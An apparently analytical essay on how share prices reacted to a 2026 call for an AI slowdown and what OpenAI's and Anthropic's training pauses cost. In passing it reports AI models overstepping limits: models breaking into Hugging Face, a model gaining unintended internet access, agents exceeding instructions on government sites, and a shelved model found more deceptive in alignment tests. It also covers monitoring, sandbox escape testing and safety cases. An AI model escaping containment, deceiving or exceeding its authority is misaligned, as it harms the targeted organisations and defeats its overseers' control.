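Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news changed the value of a company. They work out how its shares would normally have moved that day, given what the rest of the market did, and subtract this from the actual change. In its simplest form:

abnormal return = actual return − β × market return

Here β (beta) measures how strongly a share usually follows the market. Suppose Nvidia's β is 1.7. The S&P 500 fell by 0.5%, so a fall of about 0.8% in Nvidia would have been normal, and the remaining 2.5 percentage points of its fall are the abnormal return. Suppose also that Nvidia's abnormal returns have a standard deviation (a measure of their usual spread) of 2%. An abnormal return at least this large, up or down, would then occur on about one day in five. Nvidia is also large enough that its fall lowers the index, so subtracting the index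 removes part of the effect that the economist wants to measure.

Economists usually deal with this noise by averaging over many companies or many similar events. Neither works well here, because there was only one such Monday and chipmakers' shares tend to move together, so ten falling chipmakers are not ten separate pieces of evidence. Their shares had also swung further that year without any call for a slowdown. In early July, the same chip index lost 12% in two days while investors moved money from chips to software (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

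Even a precise abnormal return would not reveal how much harm investors expected from a slowdown, because it also depends on how likely they thought one was:

change in price = change in probability × effect on the price if it happens

If a slowdown would cut Nvidia's value by 30% and the weekend's news made a slowdown 10 percentage points more likely, the shares should fall by 3%. They should fall by the same amount if a slowdown would cut the value by only 6% but the news made it 50 points more likely.

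Some analysts thought a slowdown was unlikely. Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the companies had announced no moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. President Trump also rejected a slowdown that day, which made one backed by the US government less likely. Investors had heard part of the news before the weekend, because Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already drawn attention to the danger, so Friday's prices may have included some of the effect.

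Other news makes the day harder to interpret. Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline after an attack, and oil came close to $110 a barrel in the morning. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and Xinhua reported that traders saw an 88% chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday. Higher rates make data centres more expensive to finance. APA noted that investors regard technology shares as sensitive to the state of the economy, so higher oil prices probably explain some of the falls in Europe.

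OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that a slowdown would affect most directly, had no listed shares. SoftBank is a rough substitute for OpenAI because it is one of its largest investors. But Altman had said at the weekend that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, which would make SoftBank wait longer for its money. SoftBank's 10.7% fall reflects both pieces of news, and their effects can't be separated using one day's price. Anthropic had no comparable substitute.

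The gap between suppliers and buyers is better evidence than the size of any single fall. Expensive oil and higher interest rates can explain why the whole market fell, but they do not easily explain why Alphabet and Meta rose while Nvidia fell. Some caution is needed because investors had shifted from chips to software in July for other reasons, and may have been continuing that shift.

### Why buyers of chips might gain

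Luria's explanation is that a slowdown would hurt the companies that sell equipment far more than those that buy it. If AI keeps improving quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google will keep building data centres to meet demand. If progress slows, they can earn money from the capacity they already have. "They'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have," he predicted. He compared this to Amazon's decision to build fewer warehouses after the pandemic, when its cash flow surged because it kept using the ones it had.

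If Alphabet had cut its capital spending by 25% in the third quarter and had the same income, its free cash flow would have been $3.7 billion instead of minus $9.1 billion. However, its purchase commitments would have ruled out such a sudden cut.

Cutting investment leaves a company with more cash this year but doesn't necessarily make it more valuable, because it also gives up the profit from whatever it doesn't build. Suppose a company plans a $100 billion data centre. If investors value the future profits at $90 billion today, cancelling the project would make the company worth $10 billion more. If they value them at $120 billion, cancelling would make it worth $20 billion less. A rise in the share price on news of a slowdown therefore suggests that investors doubted whether some of the planned spending would pay for itself. Managers may share these doubts but build anyway because they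 fear losing customers to a rival with more capacity, a fear that a slowdown by every company would remove.

The analyst Dan Ives had a different explanation, according to Roytburg. He did not expect spending to fall, and argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers could use the time to catch up. This fits the rises in Meta and Alphabet, which both develop their own models, but does not explain why chipmakers fell, because companies racing to catch up would still need chips. Luria's account explains both movements, but does not easily explain why Amazon's shares were down that morning. Amazon had one of the largest gaps between its income and its capital spending, so it should have gained a lot from building less.

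Both explanations may be partly right, and under either, some investors would benefit from a slowdown. A $100,000 investment in a fund that follows the S&P 500 lost about $500 that day, compared with $3,300 for the same amount in Nvidia. Shareholder opposition to a slowdown is therefore likely to come mostly from people with large holdings in chipmakers or data-centre builders, and from countries whose stock markets depend on those companies, such as South Korea.

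### The following weeks

The losses did not last. On 21 September, one week after the call for a slowdown, the Nasdaq rose 599 points, or more than 2%, to a record high, according to Venema (2026, *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High*). Shares in the chip companies Intel, AMD and Arm rose sharply and led the gains because investors were optimistic about Muse, Meta's new AI agent.

Larger falls came in October, for other reasons. The Nasdaq lost 4.5% in the week to 16 October, as EconoTimes' *Meta Earnings Put AI Spending Under Scrutiny After Tech Stock Slide* (2026) reported, and the chip index lost more than 11%. EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Gains 1.61% After Weekly Loss Exceeded 11%* (2026) linked the chip index's fall to the cost of financing AI, and Ruberry (2026), in *AI stocks rally ahead of Meta earnings*, linked it to fears that the boom could not last. Prices recovered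 slightly on 19 October, but on 22 October the chip index fell another 6.7%, more than it had been down on the morning of 14 September. The S&P 500 still closed that day at 7,663, 0.6% above its close on 14 September, based on figures in EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026).

Investors also reacted badly when chip buyers promised to spend more. Meta reported good results on 21 October and raised the lower end of its spending forecast by $5 billion. Its shares were down 3% the next morning, and *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) blamed the spending. On 30 October, shares in the US technology giants fell heavily at the end of a week in which Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had all said they would keep spending heavily on data centres, according to *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over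 AI spending* (Kitson, 2026).

These falls are the reverse of Meta's rise in September, and they support Luria's view that investors wanted the buyers to spend less. But chipmakers fell on the day Meta promised to buy more from them, when they should have risen if investors had been thinking only about money moving from buyers to chipmakers. They probably fell because investors had begun to doubt that AI would earn enough to sustain such purchases for long. A slowdown would do little to ease that doubt, and could deepen it if customers were waiting for better models.

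### A model of an enforced two-year pause

In June 2026 an investor who was worried about losing money on AI shares published a model of a much harsher event. In the model, governments decide in late 2027 that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. The restrictions apply to all data centres above a certain power and slow AI progress to a fifth of its usual speed.

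| Group | First reaction | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −27.8% | −17.6% |
| Frontier AI developers | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Chipmakers | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Companies that sell AI applications | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Large cloud companies, including Meta | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Other companies | −12.0% | −0.6% |

The investor assumes that the pause cuts spending on training by 90%. Cheaper compute then encourages people to use existing models more, which replaces some of the lost demand. After the pause, regulation continues and AI improves half as fast as it would have without regulation. Investors are mostly rational but overreact at first, partly because those who bought shares with borrowed money have to sell quickly. The investor also assumes that shares were not in a bubble before the pause.

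Without a pause, the forecast is for annual economic growth to rise gradually to 30% by 2040 and for the AI industry's revenue to reach $200 trillion, far more than the whole world economy produces today. With a pause, the industry's revenue reaches $26 trillion. AI companies also need to borrow less, so interest rates in 2029 are 7% instead of 11%, which softens the fall in share prices.

The next table shows how the first fall in the S&P 500 changes when the investor varies one assumption at a time.

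| Assumption | Range | Fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of economic growth that depends on AI | Low to high | 22.5–31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new frontier training | Low to high | 22.2–31.2% |
| Annual growth in compute | 40–80% | 24.1–30.8% |
| Speed of progress after the pause, compared with no regulation | 75–30% | 24.5–30.3% |
| Length of the pause | 1–4 years | 27.5–29.6% |

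The fall is 18.9% if the first two assumptions are both low and 35.9% if both are high. Lengthening the pause from one year to four adds only 2.1 percentage points, while stricter rules afterwards add up to 5.8. Much of the loss therefore comes from the expectation that AI will never return to its old path. A company that stops for six weeks and then continues as before creates no such expectation, so its pause should cost investors much less than its length alone would suggest.

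One reader objected that the model confuses the stock market with the economy. The reader argued that money leaving AI shares does not disappear, that investors can quickly move it into the next most promising companies, and that over a longer period a pause would affect the economy mostly through productivity. In the model itself, AI revenue falls by only 2% in the first year of the pause, from $930 billion to $911 billion, but the cloud companies immediately lose a third of their value because investors expect less growth for many years afterwards. Furman's estimate that even the end of the whole boom would cost about 0.6% of GDP also suggests that a crash in AI shares need not mean a comparable fall in output. The objection is weaker against the model's share-price forecast, which already includes an almost complete recovery by companies outside AI within a year.

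Another reader doubted the scenario without a pause. AI companies might have to replace so many human workers to earn the returns they need that voters would force governments to act anyway. If so, investors in 2028 would never have counted on all of the $200 trillion in annual revenue, and a pause would lower share prices by less.

### Where September disagrees with the model

If investors on 14 September had been reacting to the pause in the model, the formula for a change in price implies that Nvidia's 3.3% fall would mean they had come to see the pause as roughly 6 percentage points more likely (3.3 ÷ 56.2). The S&P 500's 0.5% fall would mean an increase of less than 2 points. The four large buyers of chips were up by an average of about 0.9% that morning, which would mean that the pause had become 2.5 points less likely, so no single change in probability fits all three price changes.

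The most serious mismatch between the model and the market concerns the cloud companies. They lose at least a quarter of their value under every variation of the model's assumptions, but some of them gained value in September, partly because investors were reacting to a different kind of slowdown. In Luria's scenario, cloud companies stop building data centres but can still use all of their existing ones, whereas in the model an agency restricts what the existing ones may do. A cloud company could therefore benefit from a mild slowdown even though a strict pause would harm it.

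It also matters whether the investor assumes that prices before the pause are a bubble. If those prices are reasonable, companies are investing in projects that will be profitable, and stopping them destroys value. Investors' reaction to Meta's spending forecast suggests that in the autumn of 2026 many were not convinced the projects would be profitable. By 2028 AI may have earned enough to convince them, and the same companies could then have much more to lose from a pause.

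### The charge of commercial motive

If investors can gain from a slowdown, AI companies might want one for the same reason. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) lists several ways the leading developers could benefit. A voluntary slowdown might delay strict laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. A slowdown would also give the companies time to recoup their spending on existing models, and a respectable explanation if progress stalled. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best way to sell a company.

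The companies say their reason is safety. Altman told Fortune that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI's capabilities much further, and Amodei argued that "building too fast is reckless".

The suggestion that progress had stalled is the weakest part of the charge, because frontier models kept improving quickly that autumn. The argument that companies wanted to save money is better, but it applies more to cloud companies, which can build fewer data centres, than to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose take-or-pay contracts limit what they can save. The two developers could still profit by moving compute from research to customers. A wish to save money would therefore explain why a company asked for a joint slowdown, in which neither would fall behind. It does not explain why OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August without waiting for its rivals, although a pause of a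 few weeks costs too little to prove much about motives.

The effect on Anthropic's share sale is hard to judge. A call that sent AI stocks down worldwide seems unlikely to attract buyers. But judging by Meta's shares, investors sometimes reward a company for restraint, so Albergotti may be partly right.

The charge of self-interest is most convincing about the terms of a slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford safety tests that a small developer cannot, and limits on chip exports would hurt their Chinese rivals without reducing their own supply. A safety measure can be sensible and also help the companies that propose it. A commercial interest in a slowdown also makes a company's promise to slow down more credible, because the company would gain less by breaking it. But the same interest gives the company a reason to ask for rules that cost its competitors more, which is an argument for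 having someone else write them.

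## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training shortly before the September call for a joint slowdown and again a week after it, each time without waiting for its rivals. It also withheld a model it had planned to release in October. The company called the pauses costly but never said how much they cost, so outsiders have to estimate the amount from its accounts, releases and chip use.

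### The first pause

After two of its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

In early August, tests of an unreleased model, Astra, suggested that it might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its safety policy. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*. According to Fortune, the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point.

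On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such capabilities. It continued to benchmark and assess Astra but paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns*. Earlier that week, OpenAI staff had said at a security conference that some testing had already slowed, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

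On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Shepparton News reported that the company did not answer questions about when the pause had begun. OpenAI described it in the past tense, so it had probably started by 4 August. During the pause, the company tightened the security of its research environments, tested them for weaknesses with its own attacks, and extended its monitoring to more of its training.

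OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer so that it could first use smaller runs to see how the models behaved, check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that the models did what their developers intended. Many jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity also had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure environments. The engineers gave priority to safety research.

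The August announcement does not mention a pause in pretraining. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that pretraining had improved much faster in 2026, mostly because of long-running research and more compute (苏, 2026, *OpenAI又想叫暂停*). The pauses therefore do not seem to have delayed the pretraining of later models much.

The pauses did not delay the next product for long. Altman said in August that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026). GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, at most five weeks after the warning about its cyber capabilities.

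### The second pause and the shelved model

In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that the company had not intended. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Accounts differ on when the pause began. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge, gives the start as 20 September and says the pause also covered testing and any use of the models with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* says OpenAI decided to pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites in the summer. The company may have stopped on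 the 20th and announced it on the 25th, in which case the pause lasted eleven days.

OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". To test the safeguards, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October without internet access. Internal use of the most advanced models also resumed, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

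OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October. A rival that had paused in response might have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed training.

On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its ideal was a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI acknowledged that AI developers would find it hard to be as rigorous.

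The same day, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

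| What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs in which frontier models ran code or used online tools, from July | Other research jobs | A safer way to run code and a check of each job | In stages |
| Astra work below the new security standard, from 7 August | Benchmarks and assessment | A move to a more secure environment | In stages, with many jobs still waiting on 18 August |
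| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks | Smaller runs and customer products | Stronger security and wider monitoring | By 18 August |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs | Working safeguards and evidence of alignment | No announced date |
| Training and testing of the most capable models, from 20 September | Work on less capable models | Safeguards tested by AI agents | 1 October |
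| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of existing models | Better results in alignment tests | GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |

There is no public record of whether or when the largest run began. It may have been part of the restart on 1 October, and GPT-6.2 Astra could have come from it or from smaller runs. OpenAI had made the largest run wait for evidence that its models were aligned, which is harder to obtain than a security repair. Without a public record, outsiders cannot tell whether the run went ahead without that evidence.

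### What the pauses cost

In August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had required "substantial engineering work" and had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. In an essay on 30 November, it wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). That phrase is no more precise, and OpenAI used it to argue for rules that would also bind its rivals, so it had a reason to emphasize the disadvantage.

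A rough upper limit is possible for the compute that stood idle in September. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter and made an operating loss of $12.3 billion, according to 刘, so its operating costs were about $19 billion, or $1.46 billion a week. Suppose that it spent all of this on compute, that research used half, as in 2025, and that all research chips stood idle for eleven days:

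$1.46 billion × 50% × 11 ÷ 7 = $1.15 billion

Unless costs jumped in the third quarter, the pause cost much less than $1.15 billion, because OpenAI also pays staff and other bills and because the pause applied only to its most capable models. If 70% of the freed compute was used for other work, as in the hypothetical firm's six-week pause, the cost falls to $0.34 billion. Even at $1.15 billion, a firm worth $1 trillion would break even if the pause cut its chance of ruin by 0.12 percentage points.

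Shelving GPT-6.1 may have cost OpenAI about as much. GPT-6.2 Astra was available by 18 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned for a new model. OpenAI's revenue averaged $0.77 billion a week in the third quarter. If GPT-6.1 would have raised that by 10%, the company lost up to $0.54 billion in sales, or about $0.2 billion in profit at a 40% margin. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

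OpenAI's sales figures show little sign of damage so far. Its revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter and by nearly 50% in the third, which contained both pauses. Its share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue stayed at about 37%. But customers in the third quarter were paying for models that OpenAI had mostly trained before the pauses. If Altman was right that the delay would affect later releases, any loss of revenue would come in the following quarters.

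OpenAI's models also stayed near the top. When Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). However, Neon was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, and at that pace OpenAI could easily lose its place if it delayed a model by a few weeks.

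The effect on fundraising is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic might release models at different times while both prepared to sell shares. Anthropic went public in November, but OpenAI postponed its sale, probably until 2027. The pauses may have contributed to the delay, though OpenAI's growth had already disappointed investors in the spring. Oracle's lenders and shareholders did not seem worried, since they financed its OpenAI contract in November.

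The new safeguards could eventually cost more than the pauses. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of inference. If the invented firm, with its compute bill of $1 billion a week, had to monitor a quarter of its compute, it would spend an extra $50 million a week. That is $2.6 billion a year, about as much as its six-week pause cost. Deutscher suggests that OpenAI may have to raise its prices in the long term.

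The monitoring also makes very short pauses routine. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Stopping one job for an afternoon costs very little, and staff can do it without first persuading the chief executive.

### The $200 plan and the freed chips

In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs $200 a month, because it did not have enough compute. It wanted to protect capacity for existing subscribers using Astra, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Cheaper plans stayed open, as did the API, through which software developers pay to use the models.

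OpenAI turned customers away a few weeks after it had stopped some of its training, and timing may partly explain why the pause had not freed enough chips to serve them. The two-week pause had ended by 18 August, and the next one did not begin until after sign-ups had closed. The largest run was still on hold in August, but a run that has not started does not necessarily leave chips idle. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI was using compute for smaller runs and evaluations and had shifted resources from frontier training towards safety, so at least some of the freed capacity went to other research.

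The September pause probably freed more compute. A subscriber who uses $200 of compute a month needs about $73 of it in eleven days, so $100 million of freed compute could serve about 1.4 million such subscribers, probably far more than OpenAI was turning away. But on 1 October the chips would have gone back to training, and the new subscribers would still have expected service. OpenAI would have had to find other chips for them or cut them off.

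Security also makes it harder to switch a training cluster to serving the public. OpenAI had just isolated many of its research systems from the internet, so engineers would have to reconnect an isolated cluster first and isolate it again before training resumed. This may not be worth the effort for an eleven-day pause.

Work that can end at short notice suits a short pause better. OpenAI could raise usage limits for existing customers for a week, or offer a discount on large jobs that customers are willing to wait for. A six-month pause would let it accept new subscribers and order more chips before training resumed.

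The invented firm's 70% reuse is therefore plausible for a short pause only if most of the chips go to safety work and other research. That work may be valuable, but it brings in no cash during the pause. A company that needs cash immediately would benefit less from its freed chips than the earlier estimate suggests.

### Restraint or repairs

Many critics think OpenAI was only making repairs it could not avoid. The company did not notice the Hugging Face intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), and it has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents. With that many potential complaints, even a company that cared only about profit would want to fix its test environments before using them again.

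Some critics think OpenAI resumed training too soon. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about the non-profit parent's control of OpenAI, wants the parent to answer for how the company handled the Hugging Face incident, including how quickly staff resumed training and testing the same models after partial repairs.

Other people doubted that safety was the reason. 刘 reports that some internet users suspected a marketing exercise, while others worried that developers would start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason for a pause. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research did review OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes by late October.

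OpenAI said it was raising its standards as its models improved. It told reporters in August that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and that Astra had played no part in that attack. At the same briefing, Pachocki spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

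The critics' explanation fits the September pause best, since that pause followed a containment failure and ended once OpenAI had tested its repairs. It also fits much of the two-week pause in August, but it fits the restrictions on Astra less well, because they followed a test result and a commitment OpenAI had made in advance. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over how the model behaved in tests. Even that decision had a commercial side, since businesses are unlikely to want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its authority.

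OpenAI also risked losing less ground than it appeared to at the time, because its closest rival, Anthropic, had paused some of its own work that summer. Anthropic announced in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. But after its own incidents in July, it had stopped its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, along with some cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this only around 1 September, when most of the work had resumed.

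Anthropic was reacting to its own incidents, not following OpenAI's example. OpenAI's second pause also did not lead its main competitors to announce a matching stop in September. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that one company can start a joint pause by going first. They were also too short to test this well, because a rival would have had less than two weeks to decide before OpenAI resumed.

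### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed rules that would spread the cost of such pauses. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports building smarter AI but calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed to keep cautious developers from falling behind.

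To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed as a common standard on 22 November. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of it:

log perplexity = −average of ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 50% would score 0.69 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the models since GPT-6 have scored below 0.8, according to 苏. OpenAI's researchers saw models begin to solve difficult mathematical problems one after another when scores reached about 0.76. Pachocki expects models that score 0.68–0.70 to have abilities that nobody can yet foresee.

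A shared threshold would put each company at less of a disadvantage when it paused, because its rivals would have to stop at the same level. It would also be easier to check than a general promise to be careful. But a perplexity score depends on the text used to test the model, so two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text. Perplexity can also miss improvements from reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI paused in August. The incidents of July and September were failures of containment, which a perplexity score would not have revealed.

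OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. It has not proposed a number for the threshold, named anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for violations. *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary on the essay by the education researcher Stephen Downes, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". 苏 reports that some critics of Pachocki's earlier post suspected OpenAI wanted shared limits to buy time. OpenAI has just paid for two pauses, so it does have a commercial reason to want its rivals to share the cost of the next one, but a limit that also bound OpenAI could still make everyone safer.

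OpenAI said in September that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. Without a numerical threshold, an inspector or a penalty, it would once more have to decide for itself when to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to resume, while its rivals remained free to continue.

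## Anthropic's six-week training delay

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training under certain conditions even if its rivals continued. It dropped most of that promise in February 2026 because it saw little sense in stopping alone. Nine months later, it delayed its next frontier model without waiting for anyone else. It called the delay substantial but did not say how much it cost.

### What Anthropic had promised

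Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they could do and set security and safety measures for each level. If Anthropic's models became dangerous faster than its safeguards improved, it had to pause training until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic argued that this would encourage its staff to solve safety problems so that training could continue. This commitment applied regardless of what other developers did, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe with its own AI.

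A new version in October 2024 kept the duty to pause but added a broader exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without comparable safeguards, Anthropic might weaken its own safeguards, since its models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic said it would publicly admit the danger in that case and press the US government to regulate. It described the new version as more flexible and based on a year's experience.

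In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor describes the old rule as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The company now preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". One executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could reach the highest security levels without outside help.

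Under the revised policy, Anthropic would still hold back dangerous AI, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", a phrase that Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes from an Axios report. Anthropic therefore kept the promise only for periods when it has a significant lead, which is when pausing would lose it the fewest customers. Frontier developers are usually close in capability, so the promise may seldom apply.

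### Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave up some sales by limiting access to its newly announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* noted that the model seemed much better than any publicly available one. Amodei wrote in June that Mythos had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity", including possible disruption of the financial sector.

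The restriction lasted about nine weeks. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter averaged about $0.9 billion a week. If a general release in April would have raised revenue by 10%, the company gave up about $0.8 billion in sales over the nine weeks.

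The real loss may have been smaller. Anthropic was short of compute that year and might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone. Its revenue also grew by about 144% in the second quarter, which included almost the whole restriction period, so customers who couldn't buy the best model evidently kept buying the others.

### The decision of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the company wanted to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. No incident prompted the delay. It will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied with its progress by January.

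Investors had probably already heard of the delay. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported that the company's prospectus disclosed a delay to a new base model for the same security reason. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect revenue growth.

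Amodei's essay also described several related steps:

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Some launches slipped as a result, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had tested the model further.
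- It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security work in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.
- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

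Anthropic continued to sell its existing models and run smaller research projects. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement. Amodei wrote in a footnote that the smaller projects would let the company make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The 14-day wait is a trial of one of the five rules that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test these models. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the government could block training or release if safeguards had not kept up with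 capabilities.

Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei recommends for the whole industry. The difference gives a rough idea of how much more cautious the company thinks it can be when its rivals have to follow the same rule.

If a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one, they could do 14 days' worth of work with the old model in 11.7 days, so a 14-day wait for the new model sets them back 2.3 days. If the new model doubles their speed, the wait sets them back seven days. The setback grows as AI does more of the research, which is also when Amodei thinks the wait matters most.

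### An upper bound on the cost

Suppose that Anthropic's revenue would have kept growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, and that the delay moves the whole growth path back by six weeks. A quarter has 13 weeks, so at any later date:

delayed revenue = planned revenue × 1.47^(−6/13) = planned revenue × 0.84

Revenue would be 16% lower, a loss of $2.8 billion on a quarter that would have brought in $17 billion. The loss would recur every quarter and increase as the company grew. With slower growth, the same delay costs much less:

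| Growth per quarter | Reduction in revenue | Loss on a $17 billion quarter, $ billion | Loss over the next four quarters, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 16% | 2.8 | 32 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 | 9 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.7 | 4 |

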